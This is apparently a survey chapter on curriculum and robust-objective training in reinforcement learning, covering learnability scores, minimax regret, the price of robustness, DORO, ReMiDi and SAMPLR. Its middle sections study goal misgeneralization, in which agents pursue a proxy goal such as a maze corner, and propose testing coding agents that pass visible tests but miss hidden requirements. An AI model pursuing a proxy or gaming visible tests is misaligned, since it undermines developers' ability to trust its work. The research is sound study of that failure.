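Some newer training methods use learnability. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent for Craftax, a survival game with 67 achievements. They score each practice task by p(1 − p) multiplied by the value of the achievement it targets and of the later ones it leads to. They also found the weakness of learnability in an earlier curriculum, where tasks the agent failed at first became the basis for new tasks 7.5% of the time, compared with 58% for tasks it passed. To address this, their method tries new tasks first, gives extra weight to tasks the agent hasn't practiced lately, and makes some hard tasks easier until the agent starts to succeed.

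Zhu and colleagues' agents averaged a return of 46.7, compared with 41.9 for the same network without the curriculum. The researchers tested removing two other parts of the method but did not test removing the score, so it isn't clear how much learnability contributed.

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) start from an empty room and add walls whenever the agent's average return passes a threshold. If the agent hasn't passed it after a set number of tries, the method drops that maze and starts again. A second phase still ranks levels by positive value loss, but training in the maze experiment ended before that phase began, so the maze result doesn't depend on it. The agents had an average solve rate of 98% on ten difficult mazes, compared with around 80% for PLR and ACCEL. Moving on from mazes the agent has mastered or keeps failing is similar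 to prioritizing learnability, though Liu and Chen don't compare their method with SFL.

### Rival objective or better route?

Learnability can't replace regret as the objective a policy minimizes, because a policy that fails in every level has zero learnability everywhere and would count as perfect. Learnability makes sense only as a rule for choosing what to practice next. Its proponents judge it by success in the worst solvable levels, which amounts to judging it by regret. In deterministic pass-or-fail tasks, it has usually led to lower regret than the two older estimates.

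But it can miss the failures that minimax regret is supposed to catch. In the rare maze, the corner-runner's regret is 1.0, so the true-regret oracle would pick that maze at once. But the corner-runner's success rate there is zero, and so is its learnability. MNA is also zero because the corner-runner has never solved the maze, so MNA misses this failure just as the two older scores do. Biased estimates also caused trouble in a task with keys and chests that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used.

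A curriculum may still find high-regret mazes indirectly. If the cheese is one square from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner will sometimes bump into it, and practice on those mazes could teach it to look for cheese further away. Whether this happens probably depends on how often the generator places the cheese near the corner but not in it.

Small mazes are the best place to test whether learnability reliably finds high-regret situations, because a developer can compute the best return there exactly. She could train with true regret, learnability and MNA in turn, changing only the score and giving each the same computing time. Some of the mazes should involve luck, and a rare group should be ones that the usual policy always fails. She would then search all the mazes for the largest regret, rather than testing on a random sample. If learnability is reliable, the largest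 regret should fall about as far as it does with true regret. If not, it will stay near 1 because of a handful of mazes, while the success rate on the worst 1% of a random sample may still look fine.

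## Does minimax regret keep an agent on its intended goal?

A mouse that gets lost in an unfamiliar maze and a mouse that runs straight to an empty corner both have a regret of 1.0. The first can no longer navigate competently, while the second navigates as well as ever but pursues a proxy goal, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. The difference matters for safety. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning from Ngo and co-authors that training agents to be more capable in new situations, without correcting their goals, could make outcomes worse because the agents would use the extra capability to pursue the wrong goal.

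Success rates alone don't show which of the two failures occurred. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and the coin sits at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end. In a repeat of the test, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. An agent that only runs to the right also collects any coin in its path, so this rate doesn't show that the agent usually pursues the coin. A researcher therefore has to score the same behavior with both the intended reward and the reward that the suspected proxy would give.

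### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this idea into definitions. Let V(π; θ) still be the expected return under the true goal, here reaching the cheese, and let Ṽ(π; θ) be the return under the proxy goal, reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\tilde V(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi;\theta)$$

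A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best attainable true return.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. The maze is still non-distinguishing if walls seal off the corner, since every policy then gets no reward under either goal. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is distinguishing, because a mouse can take the shortest route to the corner and stay there until time runs out, which gets the maximum reward under the proxy goal but none under the true goal.

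The words "at least one" matter because another mouse could visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. That mouse would also pursue the proxy perfectly, but it would lose only a little true return by reaching the cheese late. Training in a distinguishing maze therefore penalizes some ways of pursuing the proxy and may barely penalize others.

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

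### A good average leaves room for the wrong goal

The first theorem formalizes the earlier argument that a policy can fail rarely and still be within the training tolerance ε. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof builds such a policy. Because the policy observes the level, its behavior in one level doesn't constrain its behavior in another, so the proof can choose level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, it picks a proxy-optimal behavior that loses more than C. In every other level it picks any proxy-optimal behavior, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the policy loses at most 1 in a share α of levels and nothing in the rest:

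$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}})-V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\;\le\;\alpha\cdot 1\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average shortfall there is more than βC.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training mazes, and the developer accepts any policy whose average reward is within 1% of the best. If every maze is solvable and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, the best policy averages 1. A policy that always runs to the corner averages 0.995, so the developer accepts it. That policy can fail every deployment maze if the cheese is never in the corner.

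Raising α slightly above ε doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ε is 0.01 and distinguishing mazes make up 2% of training. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses 0.02 and no longer passes, but one that ignores the cheese in half of those mazes loses 0.01 and still passes. A mouse can ignore the cheese in a fraction ε/α of the distinguishing mazes and pass, which is one in ten even when those mazes make up 10% of training.

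The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Training might equally produce a mouse that takes inefficient routes to the cheese and incurs all of its allowed regret that way.

### What a small largest regret rules out

The second theorem covers every policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. Such a policy's average true return is within ε of the best possible under any deployment distribution over the same levels.

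The proof rests on a policy that observes the level and follows the best behavior for that level. This policy has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible largest regret is zero, and any policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level. The same all-seeing policy is also the best one for the deployment distribution as a whole, which makes average regret equal to the shortfall in average return. Therefore

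$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})-V(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy that is within ε of the best on every distribution has a maximum regret of at most ε, because a distribution can put all its weight on one level. A policy is therefore acceptable under minimax regret exactly when it is acceptable under the average-case objective for every distribution.

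The difficulty lies in meeting the theorem's condition. Both theorems use the symbol ε, but a largest regret of 1% is a far stricter demand than an average shortfall of 1%, and training that achieves the second might leave the largest regret far above 1%. The guarantee also depends on the adversary. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Against the corner-runner, an adversary that never finds a maze with the cheese elsewhere can miss the highest regret by 1.0, which makes the guarantee empty.

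### When the mouse can't see the whole maze

The zero regret in the proof depends on the policy being able to observe its level. In the earlier example of two mazes that look identical until the mouse has chosen a door, no policy can have a regret below 0.5 in both. If the set includes those mazes, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0.5. A mouse that tosses a coin at the doors and, in ordinary mazes, runs to an empty corner on half of its attempts also has a maximum regret of 0.5, so its policy is a minimax-regret policy even though it pursues the proxy half of the time.

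Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding a term, the *irreducible regret gap*:

$$g(\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})=\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

A policy that approximately minimizes the largest regret is then within ε + g of the best average return. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, some policy has no regret there, so g is 0.5 and the guarantee is weak. If deployment consists of the two door mazes in equal numbers, both terms in g are 0.5, so g is zero and the policy is within ε of the best average return.

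*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* as a remedy for the stalled learning that occurs when the adversary keeps returning to such mazes. This refinement keeps only the minimax-regret policies that also act consistently with a Bayesian policy over all levels. The ReMiDi algorithm reaches such a policy if it converges, and in experiments its agents kept learning where the ordinary method stalled. The experiments on proxy goals below don't test this remedy, because their agents see the whole maze.

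### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13×13 grid in which about a quarter of the cells are walls:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top left corner.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The proxy is reaching the dish, which usually holds the cheese. Reaching either one ends the attempt. The network receives the dish's position in six copies and the cheese's in one, which makes the dish easier to learn.
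- **Keys and chests.** Only chests earn a reward, and opening one uses up a key. The usual level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key in sight is nearly always sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

The researchers mixed ordinary and distinguishing levels, varying the distinguishing share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for reference. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. In this experiment, ACCEL's edits could move walls, for example, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

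Both regret-based methods ran with two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate is the highest return the agent has ever had in a level, minus its current average there. The exact estimate uses the true best return instead of the highest one the agent has had. In the cheese mazes, a shortest-path calculation gives the true best return. In keys and chests, the program finds it by comparing 21,600 orders of collection for each level, which is feasible only in a toy environment. Every method learned from the same number of steps, but the regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware because they also play levels without learning from them.

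To check that a low score meant a wrong goal, the researchers also measured return on ordinary levels and proxy return on distinguishing levels. Agents did well on ordinary levels under every method, except in keys and chests when they had trained only on distinguishing levels. Where true return fell in distinguishing levels, proxy return rose, because the mice went to the empty corner or the empty dish, or carried more keys than there were chests to open.

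### The shares at which each method fails

The table gives the lowest share of distinguishing levels at which each method still kept agents on the true goal.

| Environment | Domain randomization | ACCEL with exact regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | 0.001% |

The other regret-based methods mostly fell in between. With the cheese in the corner, all of them kept the agent on its intended goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Robust PLR with sampled regret was the least reliable.

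If each parallel environment holds one maze per training cycle, a run of 200 million steps generates about 1.6 million mazes, and at a rate of 0.001% only about 16 of them are distinguishing. Domain randomization generated roughly the same number but used each one only once, while ACCEL stored them in its buffer, replayed them and filled the buffer with edited copies.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing 2% of coins at random, the smallest nonzero share they tried, was enough to prevent the failure. The thresholds in four small tasks were 1%, 2% and 10%, so there is probably no general figure that developers could rely on.

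ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in one case, keys and chests with sampled regret. The sampled estimate can be high only if the agent has already had a high return in that level. With ten chests this can happen by luck, but with three it seldom does, so the levels that mattered most got low regret estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, because the biased estimates distorted its training more than robust PLR's.

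They expect minimax regret to scale well because more capable systems should also be more capable adversaries, better at finding or constructing the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. In keys and chests, however, the more capable search did more harm because its target was wrong. Their argument holds only if estimates of regret improve as fast as the search does.

Good averages on distinguishing levels also hid some failures. For the corner task, the researchers took one trained agent per setting and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in a single maze. With better methods and higher shares, agents reached the cheese in more positions, but some that did well overall still regularly missed it in certain places, which a policy that truly minimized its largest regret would not do.

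### Training without a single distinguishing level

If the generator never puts the cheese outside the corner, robust PLR cannot find levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and neither can ACCEL if its edits don't move the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried three other kinds of edit, applied in sequences of twelve. In the first, the last edit could move the cheese anywhere. In the second, the last edit placed the cheese again with the same probabilities as the generator. The third randomly mixed placements like those in the second with edits that left the cheese where it was.

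The first kind prevented goal misgeneralization even at a share of zero, with both sampled and exact regret. The second did worse than standard ACCEL, because most copies of a rare maze turned back into ordinary ones. The third performed between the other two. ACCEL's advantage at low shares therefore seems to come from multiplying rare mazes, and its success at a share of zero seems to come from edits that can create them.

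A search for regret can raise the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, even if no one has identified the proxy. This matters because, as with oversampling, a developer may not suspect the relevant feature. The success when that share starts at zero arguably proves little, since a developer who thinks to let an editor move the cheese could have let the generator move it, and domain randomization keeps the agent on its intended goal when the share is high. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in CoinRun, spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

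Some evidence supports that reply. In another experiment, the rare mazes placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while in testing it could be anywhere. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods raised the share of these mazes in training and in some cases learned to find the cheese everywhere. The result probably differs from CoinRun's because of frequency, since every CoinRun training level drew its coin from the wider range.

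### Worst-case return permits the proxy too

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a worst-case objective does not also solve the problem, even though the corner-runner's return in a distinguishing maze is zero. If the least rewarding level offers at most r, any policy that earns at least r in every level is optimal, and the objective does not favor policies that do better.

In the three-policy table, r is 0.1. A mouse that always tries the door meets that standard even if, in the rare maze, it goes to the cheese on only one attempt in ten and runs to the corner, the proxy, on the other nine.

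The failure in the experiments differed from the one in the theorem. In keys and chests, as in the earlier corner mazes, agents that trained on low-return levels lost their competence even on ordinary levels, so it made little sense to ask which goal they were pursuing.

### Which goal an agent picks up

The first theorem leaves open which of the permitted policies training will find. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing colored shapes. They trained 108 agents to fetch either one object or two in a fixed order. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs.

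A single score per object, assigned separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced these choices more than color did, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived the second.

In this model, each feature has a salience, which sets how fast training raises its value. In the simplest version, training on one object also raises the value of another in proportion to the squared salience of the features they share. If shape has a salience of 2 and color a salience of 1, then after training on a red cross, a blue cross is worth 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times as much as the red cross, and a red ring is worth 0.2 times as much.

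The dish experiment shows the same effect. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network the dish's position once instead of six times, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The extra copies made domain randomization much more prone to chase the dish but made little difference to the regret-based methods. The main gap they report between the methods in that environment therefore depends on their deliberately making the dish conspicuous. But people deploying a system can't choose which misleading feature is conspicuous, and the regret-based methods were robust in either case.

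Early goals that persist could be a problem for any adaptive curriculum. A mouse may have learned to run to the corner long before the adversary starts replaying mazes with the cheese elsewhere. But those mazes penalize the old preference, which most of the second stages that Brown and Young describe did not. Training order also mattered less than they had expected from individual cases, since a version of their model that left out order predicted almost as well. They used one kind of network and trained each agent only once.

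### What the guarantee takes for granted

The developer doesn't need to know the proxy to use this method, but the simulator must contain a distinguishing level. If it doesn't, she needs another approach. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Trinh and colleagues let an agent ask for help when it is uncertain. They report that this mostly works but that their current methods have substantial weaknesses. Another approach, in *CoinRun*, lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward.

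The reward must also favor the true goal in distinguishing levels, but reward functions are least reliable in unusual situations, which are the ones an adversary searches for.

Regret may not measure the right kind of failure. The corner-runner has the maximum regret, yet it leaves the cheese where it would have been without a mouse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparison with the optimum can't separate a disappointing agent from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points: the *baseline value*, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

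Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, deploying no agent is worth 0.999, and the orthogonal value is 0. A policy with a regret of 0.01 then earns 0.99. It is nearly optimal by the second theorem's standard, but it is worse than deploying no agent and loses about 0.9% of everything people had. This doesn't matter in a maze. But if an agent can affect a great deal, its developer has to know how much deploying no agent is worth on this scale before she can tell whether a given ε is small.

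### Testing larger agents

The only published tests of regret-based training against proxy goals appear to be in these three grid worlds. As of 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also knew of no work on this problem that tested an adversary targeting learnability or diversity instead of regret.

The same concern is harder to address in language-model agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of their failures, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that in a long task a small error in the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Developers can score intermediate steps as well as final results, but the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematical reasoning. The review finds that this evidence doesn't show whether such scores would expose an agent that takes sound steps toward the wrong objective. The scores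 therefore can't replace an estimate of regret.

Programming tasks would make a good test because a developer can check the results automatically. The true goal could be to meet a written specification, and the proxy goal to pass the tests the agent can see. The two goals would coincide in most training tasks, but in between 0.001% and 10% of them, the visible tests would omit a requirement and hidden tests would supply the reward. Known solutions would give the best attainable return, so researchers could compare exact regret with sampled regret, and both with random sampling given the same computing time.

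One team should plant the proxy, and another should run the training without knowing what the proxy is. Otherwise the second team could oversample the tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. The researchers would then score the agents on new tasks, with separate scores for visible and hidden tests, because an agent that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is still competent but no longer pursues the intended goal.

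If training on exact regret kept the agent on its intended goal but training on estimated regret did not, the problem would be estimation, as in keys and chests. If both failed even though the adversary had raised the share of tasks that distinguish the intended goal from others, it would be more likely that the model had kept a goal from earlier training, or that its network was large enough to memorize the unusual tasks without changing how it handles the rest.

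## What robust objectives cost in ordinary performance

A robust objective can lower ordinary performance in several ways, and the remedies differ. Sometimes an agent can become more robust only by giving up some ordinary performance. In other cases, the objective shifts training toward bad data, learning stalls, or the agent learns the wrong probabilities. Earlier sections covered two other causes of avoidable loss: rectangular sets that allow impossible combinations of bad outcomes, and unsolvable levels that displace useful ones.

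### The price of robustness

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim gave the first cost its usual name, the *price of robustness*, in 2004. In their model, each uncertain number in a plan can differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount, and the planner sets a budget Γ for how many estimates may be wrong at once.

Suppose a van can carry 100 kg, and each parcel earns 1 and should weigh 10 kg but may weigh 12 kg. The planner loads the largest number of parcels n for which 10n + 2 × min(Γ, n) ≤ 100. The last column assumes that each parcel has a one-in-four chance of being heavy, independently of the others.

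| Budget Γ | Parcels loaded | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 94% |
| 1 to 5 | 9 | 1% |
| 6 or more | 8 | 0% |

Giving up one parcel removes nearly all the risk, and giving up a second removes the last 1%. The difference is larger in the three-policy table, where choosing the all-rounder over the corner-runner lowers the average return by 0.010 and choosing the cautious policy lowers it by 0.603.

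Image classification has the most measurements. In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on images altered, within a set limit, to mislead it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with models trained in the ordinary way. The table gives average accuracy in percent and average gaps in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) in percentage points.

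| Images and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column gives the fairest estimate of how much ordinary performance robust models lose, because it compares each one with a standard model of the same or a similar design. About half of these matches are approximate. Among the exact matches, the gap ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the baselines from the original training recipes instead of later, improved ones, which probably understates the gap.

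How much ordinary performance drops depends on how much protection the developer asks for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) varies a margin that controls the trade-off on CIFAR-10. With small margins, clean accuracy is almost as high as with ERM, but accuracy under attack drops sharply. Asking for more protection can lower clean accuracy with little gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training an existing method against a stronger attack lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. Developers who train language models on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward face a similar choice.

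Some of this loss comes from the objective, because a developer must give up performance under one condition whenever no available model is best under both. But the size of the measured gap also depends on the training method and the network. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 attack have ordinary accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best standard model, about half the average gap for all 98 models in that group. If the gap measured only an unavoidable trade-off, the most robust models should have lost the most accuracy.

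### Wrong labels look like the worst case

A classifier that has learned the right rule is still marked wrong on every mislabeled example. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the cap k on reweighting is 10. The mislabeled examples can make up 10% of the worst distribution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they can make up all of it, and the classifier can improve its worst-case loss only by fitting the wrong labels.

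In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with ERM, with CVaR and with a chi-squared ball on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both robust methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even though their loss fell steadily.

The researchers then trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 cases it fitted worst, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining cases, both robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM did slightly worse and the robust methods did much worse.

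The first test removes a fifth of the data, which may include cases that are hard but not errors. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the experiment, accepts that not all the removed cases are outliers. The test with flipped labels is better evidence because those labels were certainly wrong.

The proposed remedy, also called DORO, discards a small share ε of each training batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. On the CelebA photographs, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, CVaR had lower worst-group and average accuracy than ERM, while DORO was 3.4 points more accurate than ERM in the worst group and 1.6 points less accurate on average.

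DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data was 0.7 points for ERM, 11.5 for CVaR and 4.0 for CVaR with DORO.

The filter can discard examples from a rare group along with errors, because both have high losses. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a developer who discards the hardest 2% as suspected errors could lose all of them. In CelebA, where the smallest group is about 0.8% of the data, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO discarded 0.5% and fell when it discarded more.

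Zhai and colleagues also prove that some of this loss in performance is unavoidable. If a share ε of the training data is arbitrary noise and the losses on clean data have a bounded second moment, then in some cases every method falls short of the best possible CVaR by an amount proportional to √ε. This limit comes from the objective and the data, but much of the instability comes from the algorithm, since DORO reduces it.

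### When the largest regret can't fall any further

Minimax regret has a drawback of its own when an agent can't see everything that matters. The main example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* is a version of the earlier door mazes. Two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

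An agent can do no better in the T-mazes than toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1.0 in each. Regret in an ordinary maze can never exceed 0.9. Minimax regret compares agents only by their highest regret, so among agents that toss a coin in the T-mazes, it ranks one that fails every ordinary maze equal to one that solves them all.

This tie becomes a practical problem in training because, at equilibrium, the adversary picks each T-maze half of the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The agent therefore gets no practice on the mazes where it could still improve, which the paper calls *regret stagnation*. Entropy bonuses or a slower adversary may keep some ordinary mazes in training, but the agent would still spend most of its practice on levels where it can no longer improve.

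Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, the remedy mentioned in the last section, breaks the tie in stages:

1. Solve the usual game between agent and adversary.
2. Fix the agent's behavior in every situation it could meet in the levels the adversary chose, and remove those levels from the adversary's list.
3. Solve the game again on the remaining levels, with the agent free to change its behavior only in other situations.
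4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has chosen every level.

In the example, the first stage fixes the agent's behavior on the coin toss. The second stage leaves only ordinary mazes, which the agent learns to solve. The agent's regret in the removed levels does not change, because its behavior there is fixed. A stage also cannot raise the largest regret among the remaining levels, because the agent could always keep its old policy.

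The fixed behavior can still lower performance in ordinary mazes. If an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze at first, the agent must start it the way it settled on for T-mazes, even if another start would be better.

ReMiDi approximates these stages with several buffers of levels. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts a new buffer and rejects levels that the agent can't tell apart from earlier ones. It updates a single policy, but only on the parts of each attempt that couldn't have happened on levels in earlier buffers.

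The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and the payoff is 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. In the others the answer is hidden and the payoffs are ten times as large. A random guess in a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling a wrong lever in a visible level has a regret of only 2, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Robust PLR and ReMiDi both guessed correctly about one time in 64 in hidden levels. In visible levels, ReMiDi always chose the correct lever, while robust PLR failed.

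In simulated walking tasks, the adversary could either disturb the robot's movements or demand an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. The table gives average returns when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Worst-return adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

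Both baselines are adversarial, so the results show that ReMiDi repairs regret-based training, but not whether it performs as well as ordinary domain randomization.

"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" tests ReMiDi on tasks built to produce regret that can't fall, and reports that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason it gives is that inaccurate estimates of regret hide the problem. An adversary that measured regret exactly would return to the T-mazes more reliably, so the better estimates that earlier sections called for could make stagnation worse. ReMiDi also needs to know whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier level, which is easy to compute in these small tasks but may not be elsewhere.

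### A curriculum that teaches the wrong odds

Icy roads are rare, and a driver usually can't see the ice. A training method that seeks out difficult levels might show a self-driving car icy roads half the time. The car would then drive slowly in fair weather, because it has learned that invisible ice is common.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. It matters only for factors that stay uncertain after the agent has looked. Writing τ for what the agent has observed so far, its belief about the level is

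$$P(\theta\,|\,\tau)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(\tau\,|\,\theta)$$

If only one level θ fits the observations, its training frequency P(θ) doesn't affect what the agent does, as long as it isn't zero. A mouse that sees the cheese doesn't need to know how often cheese appears there. If several levels fit, their training frequencies determine which one the agent favors.

In the first experiment, the agent goes through up to eight rooms and then chooses between an apple and a banana. The apple is the right choice 70% of the time and earns 3 when it is right. The banana is right the other 30% of the time and earns 10 when it is right. The agent can't tell which is right, so it should always eat the banana, which earns an average of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

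Suppose an adversary chooses which fruit is right in order to raise regret. At equilibrium, it makes the apple right in 10 of 13 levels (77%), because both fruits are then worth the same on average. The agent eats the banana 10 times in 13, which earns 2.79 under the true odds. In the experiment, training didn't settle at this equilibrium. The share of apple levels under robust PLR swung rapidly, so the better choice kept changing, and robust PLR had the lowest return of the methods tested. Domain randomization used the right odds, but its agent struggled to get through the rooms, and its return stayed at about 1.0.

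A simple fix worked well here. The curriculum chose the rooms, while the simulator always picked the correct fruit according to the true odds. But on icy roads, the same fix would make ice as rare in training as in deployment, so the car would get little practice handling skids.

The more general fix, *SAMPLR*, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. Choose a track with high estimated regret, however icy it is, and let the agent drive on it.
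2. At each step, copy the car's exact position and speed into a second simulator.
3. Redraw the hidden ice in the second simulator from the true odds, updated on what the agent has experienced so far.
4. Apply the agent's action there, and train the agent on the reward and next state that result.
5. Continue on the original track.

The car therefore gets into situations that only ice would cause, but it learns from outcomes that occur as often as they would under the true odds. Jiang and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of the best policy on the levels with the highest regret, the resulting policy is within ε of the best on every level under those odds.

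The method was tested on simulated Formula One tracks with invisible ice. In training, about 6% of each track was icy on average. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice from true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
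| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust PLR came last in every row, including the icy ones. It had trained the agent on less ice than domain randomization did, because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and regret can therefore be larger on them. The distorted training distribution was too optimistic in this case, and the agent lost ordinary performance without gaining any protection.

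SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state and the true odds of the hidden factor. The developer therefore still has to choose a prior, but a smaller one, since they need to know how common ice is but not how common each track layout is. The curriculum must also cover everything that can happen in deployment. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that an adversary that trains the agent only on the T-mazes breaks this condition.

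This loss in ordinary performance comes from how the developer defines a level. If each possible arrangement of ice is its own level, regret compares the car with a driver who knows where the ice is, and the adversary chooses where to put the ice, which is really a matter of chance. If a level specifies only the track and the true odds of ice, regret compares the car with a driver who knows those odds, and the adversary can't distort them.

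### Smaller sets

Defenders of robust objectives often attribute the loss in ordinary performance to an uncertainty set that is too large. The van example supports them, and so does a method that limits which examples the adversary can single out. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), the adversary is a small network that takes the main model's features and the correct label as input and selects which examples to emphasize. It can learn simple rules, such as "waterbirds on land", but lacks the capacity to memorize scattered labeling errors. The method doesn't need group labels for the training examples. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

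| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 71.0 | 95.4 | 46.9 |
| CVaR | 96.3 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 94.1 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 80.9 |
| Group DRO | 93.2 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 88.4 |

On CelebA, CVaR loses 13.2 points of average accuracy and gains 17.8 in the worst group, while group DRO loses 3.1 and gains 41.5. An uncertainty set that matches the real shift can therefore improve worst-group accuracy more while reducing average accuracy less. The constrained method also kept a clear lead over CVaR on data with added wrong labels.

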